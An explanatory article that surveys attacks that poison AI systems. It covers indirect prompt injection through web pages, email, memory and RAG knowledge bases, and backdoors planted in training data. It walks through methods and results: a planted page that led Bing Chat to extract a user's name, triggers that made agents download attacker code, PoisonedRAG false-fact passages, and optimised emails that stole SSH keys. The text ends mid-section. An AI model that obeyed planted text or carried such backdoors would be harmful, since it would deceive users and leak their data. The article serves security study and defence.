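# Context Poisoning: Attacks on AI Systems Through Retrieved Documents, Memory, Email, PDFs and Web Pages

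## How text reaches a deployed model, and the two places to poison it

Context poisoning is an attack in which someone places malicious text where an AI system's language model will read it. The text may be in a web page, an email, a PDF, a document in a company's files or a note that an assistant has saved about its user. It changes what the model produces without changing the model itself. In training-time poisoning, which many people call model poisoning, the attacker instead corrupts the data or the process from which the model learns, so the finished model has the behaviour the attacker wanted wherever it is used.

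### How a model produces a response

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which researchers write together as θ. Training repeatedly adjusts θ so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of examples. Developers then usually train it further on smaller sets of good answers and human ratings. θ stays fixed while people use the model, so conversations don't change it. A chatbot that seems to have learned a user's name has the name in the text it is working from.

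That text is the context, c: everything the model receives for one response. The user's question is often a small part of it. The company behind an application normally puts its own instructions first (the system prompt), and the software adds the earlier messages and whatever material it has fetched. If s is the system prompt, h the history of the conversation, r the fetched material and u the user's new request, then

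c = s + h + r + u

where the plus sign means only "followed by". The order varies between applications. The software cuts the whole string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes an output f_θ(c). It does this one token at a time. For each position i it calculates a probability for every possible next token, p_θ(y_i | c, y_1 … y_(i−1)), picks one, adds it to the string and repeats. All of c enters into each of these calculations, so a sentence anywhere in the context can shift any word of the answer.

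The output f_θ(c) depends on the weights θ and the context c, and an attacker can change either. In training-time poisoning, the attacker slips bad examples into the training data, so training produces different weights θ′. Everyone who uses the model then gets f_θ′(c), though the bad behaviour may not appear until the input contains a phrase the attacker chose. In context poisoning, the weights remain θ and the attacker changes c to c′. The output f_θ(c′) goes wrong only while a user's context contains the planted text.

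### Why the context is open to attack

Instructions and data reach a language model as one stream of tokens. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to this fact. They compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. This fix has no exact equivalent for a language model, which has only one input.

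Applications try to keep the parts distinct by wrapping each in markers that label it as the developer's instructions, the user's message or a search result, and developers train models to give the developer's text priority. But the markers are tokens in the same stream, and the priority is a trained tendency that the format does not enforce. When a retrieved page contains an instruction, the model may treat it as part of the page's content or follow it, depending on the wording, the model and the surrounding text. Vassilev and colleagues reviewed the mitigations available in early 2025, including training models on levels of trust, and found that none protected fully against every technique. They suggest building applications on the assumption that injection is possible wherever a model takes in untrusted text.

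### Four ways for outside text to enter

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a model with documents when a user asks a question. A company loads its manuals or contracts into a knowledge base. Software cuts them into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. When a question comes in, the software computes its embedding too, finds the few nearest passages and pastes them into the context. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, a user asks a financial assistant for the net income of a firm named ACME in the first quarter of 2020; the system finds two documents about ACME's results and the model answers from them. RAG is attractive because a company can change the information the system uses by editing a document, without retraining the model, but anyone else who can get a document into the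 collection can change that information too.

Tools connect a model to other software, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a calendar. The developer describes the available tools in the context. When the model outputs a correctly formatted request for a tool, the application runs the tool and adds the result to the context. A search therefore brings in pages that strangers wrote, and a mail tool can send the user's private data out.

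An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. At step i the model produces an action a_i = f_θ(c_i), the software carries it out and obtains a result o_i, and the next context is

c_(i+1) = c_i + a_i + o_i

The loop continues until the task is finished. If the first web page an agent opens contains a payload, the payload is in o_1 and stays in c_2 and every later context unless the software trims it. It can influence each subsequent action, often with nobody watching the intermediate steps.

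Persistent memory carries text from one conversation into later ones. An assistant with memory saves notes in a database that belongs to the user and loads or searches them in later sessions. *Memory*, an entry in ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, explains that users manage the memory through ordinary conversation, for example by asking the assistant to remember a preference, so an attacker who gets text into the context can make the same kind of request. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes an industry that now adapts its agents by giving them memories instead of fine-tuning them (training them further on special examples). He argues that this moves the risks of fine-tuning out of a controlled training process and into systems that are already running.

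### The first account of indirect prompt injection

Before 2023, research on prompt injection (overriding a model's instructions through its input) mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks by someone else, which it named indirect prompt injection. Microsoft had just released Bing Chat, a version of GPT-4 that could search the web and read the page open in the user's browser. An attacker could plant instructions on a website for a search to retrieve, email them to someone whose assistant read their mail, or trick a user into pasting them.

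The researchers tested the idea on Bing Chat, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and their own chat applications, built on OpenAI's models. Their applications had mock tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, looking up an address book and saving notes. These tools all returned prepared material, so no attack could reach a real system. For Bing Chat, they put the payloads in pages on their own machines and opened these in the browser, which let them attack the real product without publishing the payloads on the web.

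In one Bing Chat session, the payload told the model to get the user's real name and avoid suspicion, but gave it no script for the conversation. A researcher, playing the user, asked about the next day's weather. The model answered, then asked about the user's plans for the day and their work. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it pressed the user to follow a link containing a code derived from the name, which would have passed the name to the attacker. Other payloads made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly, slant its answers toward a political persona or offer a gift card that did not exist. Bing Chat blocked some text when a user typed it but let it through when it came from a page.

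The researchers tested bolder attacks on mock applications. A model with access to email read a message containing a payload, looked up the user's contacts and sent the payload on to them, as a computer worm does. Another fetched new instructions from a mock attacker's server before answering the user, and those instructions were to talk like a pirate. The memory trial is the most relevant to what came later. A payload made the model save part of the attack in its notes. After the researchers reset the application, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the previous conversation from memory, when it began talking like a pirate again.

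Copilot was a harder target. A comment planted in a code package could influence the suggestions a programmer saw, but the effect was much weaker inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues showed that text from a third party could take control of a deployed product. They left open how often this would work and on whom, since they reported no attack success rates and the person who gave away a name was a member of the team. The models they tested are also long out of date.

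### Planted instructions and planted false facts

All of those payloads were instructions. A harmless example is a recipe page with a line asking any AI system that summarises it to finish with a rhyme about soup. If a user asks for a summary and gets the rhyme, the model has treated part of its data as a command.

A payload can also work without any command, by stating something false. This is false-fact poisoning. Suppose a town's knowledge base contains a page stating that the library closes at four, when it closes at six. A resident asks the town's assistant about opening hours, the software retrieves the page and the model answers "four". The assistant has found the relevant passage and relied on it, as its developer intended. A perfect way to stop models from obeying retrieved text would therefore prevent the soup rhyme but not the wrong closing time. To catch the false fact, a system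 needs some reason to doubt the page, such as a better source or a record of who wrote it.

The distinction is whether the payload is an instruction or a falsehood, and it has little to do with the harm. Greshake and colleagues used instructions to make Bing Chat give users wrong summaries. A planted falsehood can also lead to an action, for instance when an agent asked to pay a bill finds the wrong account number in its files and sends the money there.

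### What the security catalogues call these attacks

The organisations that catalogue attacks on AI do not share a vocabulary, and they differ most over the word "poisoning".

In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues restrict poisoning attacks to the training stage. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters, for example by publishing a pre-trained model with a hidden fault for others to build on. The everyday sense of "model poisoning" is broader and covers both. Vassilev and colleagues classify text planted for a deployed model as indirect prompt injection, which they define by the attacker's ability to alter the documents or pages that the model takes in while running. The definition does not require the planted text to contain an instruction, so it also covers false facts. They list "knowledge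 base poisoning", the corruption of a RAG system's documents, as a technique of indirect prompt injection, although their glossary does not count attacks at that stage as poisoning.

MITRE uses the phrase "context poisoning" in a more specific sense. Its *AI Agent Context Poisoning* technique describes an adversary who manipulates the context of an agent's language model and so persistently changes the agent's behaviour. It was one of 14 techniques and sub-techniques added to ATLAS through a collaboration with the security company Zenity. The technique has two forms. In the memory form, the change survives into future chat sessions. In the thread form, the instructions last for the rest of one conversation, which may run over several sessions and include several people. For example, if an agent is in a shared Slack channel, one person's malicious message can affect how it later treats the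 others. In this scheme, prompt injection is how the text gets into the context.

MITRE ATLAS has a separate entry for poisoned document collections, *RAG Poisoning*, which covers malicious content in any data that a RAG system indexes, including both false information and planted instructions. Another entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, covers content left on a victim's system for an agent's tools to pick up. ATLAS thus sorts attacks largely by where the text is placed, while NIST sorts them by the stage of the model's life.

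The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, keeps one list for applications built on language models and another for agents. According to a summary by the software company Respan, the first list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the second replaces it once the model has tools and keeps memory between sessions. Many incidents fall on the border between the two.

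Entry ASI06 in the agents' list is Memory and Context Poisoning, which a release candidate had called Memory & Context Injection. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, defines its scope as poisoning RAG stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge or set off risky behaviour across sessions or agents. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by the entry's own co-lead, identifies persistence as the decisive feature, meaning that the agent takes in untrusted content and carries it forward. Its example is a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After a user copied a code repository and approved the installation of a package that the agent had suggested, the payload reached the agent's memory and then its system prompt, where it could influence work on other projects even after a restart. Anthropic closed that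 path by removing user memories from the system prompt.

OWASP published a new edition of its language-model list in August 2026, which it says draws on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). The list ranks Prompt Injection first and Data and Model Poisoning fifth. This separation looks like NIST's division between use and training, and most of the changes listed by the security firm Invicti make the division clearer. Prompt Injection now includes attacks that persist in memory, and Data and Model Poisoning includes the subversion of fine-tuning. The division is less clear for RAG. The 2025 edition counted the manipulation of embedding data as data poisoning, along with that of pre-training and fine-tuning data, though changing a stored embedding doesn't change the model's weights. Both editions also have an entry for flaws in RAG systems, called Vector and Embedding Weaknesses.

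One attack can therefore go by several names. On these definitions, three simple cases would fall as follows.

| Case | Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction on a web page changes one answer | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt Injection |
| A false statement enters a RAG knowledge base | Knowledge base poisoning, under indirect prompt injection | RAG Poisoning | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses; for agents, Memory and Context Poisoning |
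| An instruction on a web page ends up in an assistant's memory | Indirect prompt injection | AI Agent Context Poisoning, memory form | Prompt Injection; for agents, Memory and Context Poisoning |

Engineers who build agents also use "context poisoning" for cases with no attacker. A model makes a mistake early in a long task, the mistake stays in the context, and the model relies on it in later steps. As in an attack, the fault is in the context, not the weights. Greshake and colleagues noted related accidents in the first months of search chatbots, which produced hostile replies after reading ordinary web pages and in one episode cited each other's misinformation. OWASP's definition of prompt injection, as given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, can also cover accidents, because it includes input from a legitimate user that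 changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

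## Poisoning the training data: the 250-document experiment

Most of the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting text into the training data. Earlier studies of training-time poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On this assumption, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text. To control 0.1% of the data for a model trained on 260 billion tokens, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens.

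Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned documents in the training data matters. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of several sizes from scratch and compared the effect of the same number of poisoned documents on each. They found that 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested.

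### The attacker and the backdoor

The attacker in this study can alter a fixed number of training examples in any way. The attacker wants to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen in advance. The backdoor must stay hidden, so the model has to behave normally and keep its abilities when the trigger is absent. Ordinary testing can easily miss it because the testers don't know the trigger.

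In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues tried to make the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a short made-up keyword) and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. Anthropic suggests that an attacker could put the trigger on a website to make models unusable when they retrieve its pages. The researchers chose gibberish mainly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, only shows up reliably after further training.

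### The 72 training runs

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. This made 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, and they ran each one three times.

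To measure success, they gave each model 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and let it continue. They then calculated the perplexity of each continuation y_1 … y_n:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p_θ(y_i | c, y_1 … y_(i−1)) )

Perplexity is low when the model assigns a high probability to each next token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers compared the perplexity of continuations with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded by that point.

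The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The table gives the amount of training text, the share of that text made up by 250 documents, and the approximate rise in perplexity late in training, read from Anthropic's charts.

| Model | Training tokens | Share that was poison | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
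| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the share is

(250 × 1,680) / (20 × 13 billion) = 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016

or 0.00016%, about one token in every 620,000. The smallest model had a share more than 20 times as large, yet its backdoor appeared later in training and was weaker. With 500 documents the four sizes behaved almost identically. In the 600-million model, the gibberish set in after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether the researchers halved or doubled the clean text.

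Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate again followed the number of poisoned examples, as it did in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language switch passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates above 70% in 11 of 12 models with only 10 poisoned examples among 1,000, at each model's most vulnerable setting.

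### How a poisoned document becomes behaviour

In these experiments the researchers put the poison straight into the training data. A real attacker would first have to get it collected and past the filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted in the comment sections of other people's websites. They worked with pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated the comments on saved copies so as not to disturb any real site. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

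0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. To place 250 documents at that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. The estimate rests on one openly published set of filters, and the large AI companies may use stricter ones. The route also matters: text placed in online advertisements never reached the training data, because the archive saves pages before the advertisements load.

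Once a document is in the training data, the software handles it like any other. For a document x_1 … x_n it calculates a loss,

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1))

which is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that actually came next. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so the model can lower its loss on them only by spreading probability over the whole vocabulary once the trigger has appeared. Each poisoned document moves the weights a little further toward doing this. Ordinary documents do not contain the trigger, so they do little to directly undo the link between the trigger and random output, which may be why extra clean text made so little difference.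 Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned examples. The attack needed more examples when they packed many into the same update, which supports this idea.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026), researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, and their colleagues examined what such a link consists of inside the weights. They studied Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. In the version with 8 billion weights, three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French. The researchers ran this model on a text with the trigger and again with the trigger replaced by noise. They then copied the internal values of one component at a time from the first run into the second, to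 measure how much each one restored the switch to French.

The model processes the trigger in three stages. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, combine the trigger's tokens at the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that a detector trained to recognise French classifies as English. The final layer turns it into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found in three sizes of Gaperon that many of the heads that respond to the trigger also handle ordinary French or German, so the backdoor reuses parts that the model needs anyway.

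This makes a backdoor hard to remove. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the trigger by corrupting the values at that last position, but this also damaged the model's normal abilities. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) broke the internal values down into thousands of features and found some that detected the trigger almost perfectly. But switching off the detectors in the attention and feed-forward parts of the model rarely stopped the language change. Features in the stream of values that passes from layer to layer gave more control, at least for French. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a way to find part of an unknown trigger from the weights alone. It worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but models could be trained to defeat it.

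After training, the developer copies the files containing the weights to every server that runs the model, or publishes them for download, and every copy contains the backdoor.

### What later training might undo

Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor like theirs would persist in a publicly released model. Their largest model was small even by 2025 standards, and producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. The models poisoned to produce gibberish also did not get the later training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

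In a small test, the team fine-tuned the poisoned language-switching models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and with Pythia it fell almost to zero. The test favoured the defence because the examples trained directly against the planted behaviour. Continued pretraining on clean text also weakened the backdoor, though slowly.

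Graf and colleagues measured how later training affects a different kind of poison, which had no trigger and favoured one company over a rival. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept far more of the bias, which suggests that later training removes more of the poison from larger models.

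### From gibberish to an agent's action

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, reached the opposite result with a triggered backdoor. They asked whether poison in the pretraining data alone could survive all the later stages of training and make an agent take a harmful action. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, in three stages: training on worked examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that software could mark.

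The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model. The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a targeted company's computers. They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, and others stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose.

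The researchers tested each agent on about 1,000 requests, 32 times each, and counted how often the command appeared in its output. Another model judged that nearly all of these commands would work if someone ran them. The results below are for the prose documents at the 0.1% poison rate, after all the training stages.

| Model | File path: at least once in 32 attempts | File path: single attempt | Rare string: at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
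|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues lead with the figures for 32 attempts, reasoning that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. In a single attempt, the file path trigger works on the 4-billion-parameter model about half the time. The rare string worked on few requests, even when they were repeated many times. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% of requests would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

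The later training did not remove the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file path, the 32-attempt rate was 92.0% after the worked examples and 92.7% at the end. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability. The imitation conversations were much less effective than the prose, with a rate of 3.2% against 92.7%. Results also varied between repeated runs. The three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file path ended with rates from 24.4% to 83.5%.

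This study differs most from Souly and colleagues' in the number of documents. A rate of 0.1% meant roughly half a million documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests in a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model. With 250, the attack never worked in any of five runs. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple behaviour measured straight after pretraining. An action that had to survive agent training needed far more poisoned documents, at least in models of this size. Success rose with model size, so larger models might need fewer, but nobody has published such a test on a model as large as those companies now deploy. Hu and colleagues also planted only a fixed command, not one that adapts to the computer it runs on.

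### What the attacker cannot control

The attacker doesn't control most of what decides the outcome. Website owners decide whether a comment stays up, and whoever runs the crawler decides which pages to save and when. The developer chooses the filters, the mixture of sources and the later training, and can change any of them between models. Anthropic argues that getting material into the training data was always the main obstacle, more than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

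The attacker must then wait for the developer to train a model on the data and release it, which may take many months or never happen. Until then, an outsider cannot check whether the attack worked. The attack can fail even when the poisoned data gets into the training set. The training data of Apertus, another open model family, includes 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, that were meant to make a trigger produce German. In early tests by Antoun and colleagues, the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger.

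After the model is released, an attacker who relies on a rare string must still get it into the model's context by planting it in a web page, a message or a file that the model will read.

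## Retrieved documents: PoisonedRAG and the tests that followed

Text planted in a knowledge base can affect answers as soon as the RAG system has indexed it, even if no model has been trained on it. But it has to outrank other text in the collection, because the model receives only the few passages that the search returns for each question.

### How a RAG system chooses passages

A RAG system compares the embedding of the question with the embeddings of the passages, or chunks, in its knowledge base. Each embedding is a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, produced by a separate embedding model rather than the model that writes the answers. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 152 papers, describes chunk length as a compromise. The main point is harder to pick out in a chunk that is too long, and a chunk that is too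 short may break up the meaning.

The usual way to compare the question's vector q with a chunk's vector v is cosine similarity:

cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (|q| |v|)

To get the dot product, q · v, the software multiplies each number in q by the number in the same position in v and adds up the results. |q| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Some systems use the dot product alone, which favours longer vectors. The software then puts the k most similar chunks into the context, which is called top-k selection; k is often 5 or 10. Many systems first pass a longer list of candidates to a reranker, a second model that compares each one with the question more carefully. Some assistants search their stored memories in the same way.

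Suppose a resident asks a town's assistant when the library closes. To keep the arithmetic short, the embeddings here have only two numbers, and the question's is (3, 4), with length 5. The passage on the library's opening hours has the embedding (8, 15), with length 17, so

cos = (3 × 8 + 4 × 15) / (5 × 17) = 84 / 85 ≈ 0.988

| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Library opening hours | (8, 15) | 0.988 |
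| Library closures on public holidays | (5, 12) | 0.969 |
| Evening events at the library | (4, 3) | 0.960 |
| Borrowing rules | (7, 24) | 0.936 |
| Swimming pool opening hours | (15, 8) | 0.906 |
| History of the library building | (12, 5) | 0.862 |
| Parking permits | (1, 0) | 0.600 |

With k = 5, the model receives the first five passages. A new text has to score more than 0.906 to join them.

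### The two conditions in PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, worked out what a planted text needs in order to change an answer. Their attacker chooses a question Q and a wrong answer R, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. The attacker then adds a set of planted texts Γ to the knowledge base D. If E(Q; D ∪ Γ) stands for the top k passages from the combined collection, the attacker wants to maximise

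(1/M) Σ 1[ f_θ(Q_i, E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ)) = R_i ]

over M chosen questions. The bracket counts as 1 when the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 when it does not, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

The attacker cannot read the knowledge base or query the model, and so cannot solve this directly. Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions for each planted text P:

- Retrieval condition: P is in E(Q; D ∪ Γ), meaning that it ranks in the top k.
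- Generation condition: f_θ(Q, P) = R, meaning that the model gives the wrong answer when P is the only passage it has.

These requirements can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer, while a passage giving the false answer might rank too low. The attack therefore builds its text, P, from two parts, S followed by I. A language model writes I, a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer, and the attacker tests it and tries again if it fails. A working passage took fewer than three attempts on average. S is meant to raise the ranking. If the attacker knows nothing about the embedding model, S is the question itself. An attacker who has the embedding model's weights can adjust S to make the text even more similar to the question. The finished text contains no command, so this is false-fact poisoning.

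The researchers tried the attack on three public collections, with 100 questions for each. They planted five texts per question and set k to 5. The table gives the results for Google's PaLM 2 when the attacker did not know the embedding model.

| Collection | Passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% |
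| MS MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 91% |

Across eight models, all from 2023 or earlier, the attack's success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. On Natural Questions, both parts of the planted text mattered, the copy of the question and the false passage. When the planted texts contained only the question, the search always found them, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time. The false passages alone took 48% of the top five places and succeeded 69% of the time. The search returned planted texts for 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of those answers changed.

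### Five planted texts among five

Five texts are about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions collection, but 96% of the passages given to the model were planted, so it usually had no true passage to compare with the false ones. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, but for a different reason, because training uses every document while a search returns only a few.

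The library example shows the difference this makes. If an attacker plants five texts that each score 0.99, they take all five places and the true opening hours drop to sixth. If the attacker plants only one, it comes first and pushes out the swimming pool, but the true hours are still there in second place. Zou and colleagues measured how often the model gave the wrong answer with different numbers of planted texts among the five:

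| Planted texts among the five retrieved | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

The overall success rate depends on both conditions. If m is the number of planted texts that reach the top k, then

P(success) = Σ P(m retrieved) × P(wrong answer | m retrieved)

Suppose an attacker plants one text and it reaches the top five results 96% of the time. If the attack works 48% of the time when the text is retrieved and never works otherwise, the overall success rate is 0.96 × 0.48, or about 46%. This is less than half the published figure, but still high for a single short text among millions.

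The automatic scoring also slightly inflated the attack's success rate, because it counted any response that contained the wrong answer. It counted one response that attributed the music of *The Phantom of the Opera* to John Williams "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. When the researchers checked GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions by hand, the attack's success rate was 92%, compared with 97% under automatic scoring.

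### Whether the planted text is retrieved at all

PoisonedRAG plants a false statement about the subject of the question, so the planted text is already fairly similar to the question. An instruction is harder to get retrieved, because a command to send someone's files away has little in common with a question about travel expenses. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that most earlier tests of indirect prompt injection avoided this problem. Some put the payload in the latest email and had the user ask about that email. Others searched a collection that held only the malicious text, or needed the user to type special trigger words.

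Chang and colleagues used 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each collection, they took 100 ordinary questions and planted one text per question. When the text was just a plain instruction, it never reached the top five results in any collection. They then put a short string in front of it, only to raise its similarity to the question. To find the string, they generated many candidates, scored them with the embedding model, kept the best and generated more like those. The attacker needs access to the embedding model, which companies such as OpenAI sell as an online service, but not to the knowledge base. The search cost about $0.21 per question.

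With the added string, the search retrieved the instruction nearly every time in most collections. On the two harder ones, MS MARCO and ArguAna, a longer string usually raised the rate above 80%. Success depended on how well the fifth-best honest passage matched the question (0.906 in the library example). On MS MARCO, this score averaged about 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. A knowledge base that covers a subject thoroughly is therefore harder to poison on that subject. The size of the collection made no visible difference, and larger and newer embedding models gave no protection.

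The attacker needs to know, or guess, which embedding model the system uses. A search using OpenAI's model retrieved strings built for a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family only 10% of the time. Searches using other models retrieved strings built for OpenAI's model 74% of the time on average.

### The test with one poisoned email

Chang and colleagues then tested the whole sequence, from an ordinary request to a harmful action. They used one employee's mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public archive of the bankrupt energy company's email. A language model wrote ten requests that someone with this mailbox might make, such as summarising how a certain kind of deal is completed. For each request, the researchers planted one email and ran the test five times.

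The most serious goal was to make the system run a script that stole the user's SSH keys, which are files that let their holder log in to other computers. This succeeded in 80% of trials when several GPT-4o agents divided the work, but in only 2% with a single GPT-4o agent. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent that runs code in the larger system sees only a request from another agent, not the email behind it. Success also depended heavily on the goal, as the single agent sent a phishing link to all of the user's contacts in 98% of trials.

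The 80% figure shows that one email can be enough, but it is weaker evidence of how hard retrieval is. In the same test, putting a copy of the user's question before the payload also got the email into the top five every time, and the theft then succeeded in 56% of trials. The rate was 58% when the researchers placed the payload directly in the context. The version that reached 80% combined the optimised string with a copy of the question, so the added text may also have made the agents more likely to act on the email. In another of their tests, where the email had to make the agent spread it further, a simple copy of the question got the email into the top five only 56% of the time.

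The attacker in these tests also knew the question in advance. Real users word their questions in many ways, but rewording the question reduced retrieval by less than 10 percentage points in most of the collections. Chang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as evidence that poisoned email also threatens real products. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and they did not test systems with a reranker or keyword search, either of which might have kept the poisoned text out.

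### How the design of the system changes the result

False statements are retrieved more easily than instructions. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) had a language model write passages of 80 to 120 words that stated a wrong answer in the style of the surrounding documents, with nothing added to improve their ranking. These passages reached the top ten results for about 61.5% of questions, whereas the plain instructions in Chang and colleagues' tests never reached the top five.

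Korn tested whether some RAG designs resist a single false document better than others. The test compared four systems, all running on GPT-5-mini. It used 921 questions from Natural Questions for which the search normally found a passage with the right answer, and one planted text per question.

The standard system searched once and answered from ten passages. The agentic system let the model decide what to search for and whether to search again. In the debate system, called MADAM-RAG, a separate copy of the model read each of the ten passages, the copies argued over several rounds, and another copy wrote the conclusion. The recursive system gave the model far more text, typically about 2,600 passages, and let it write small programs to search and compare them.

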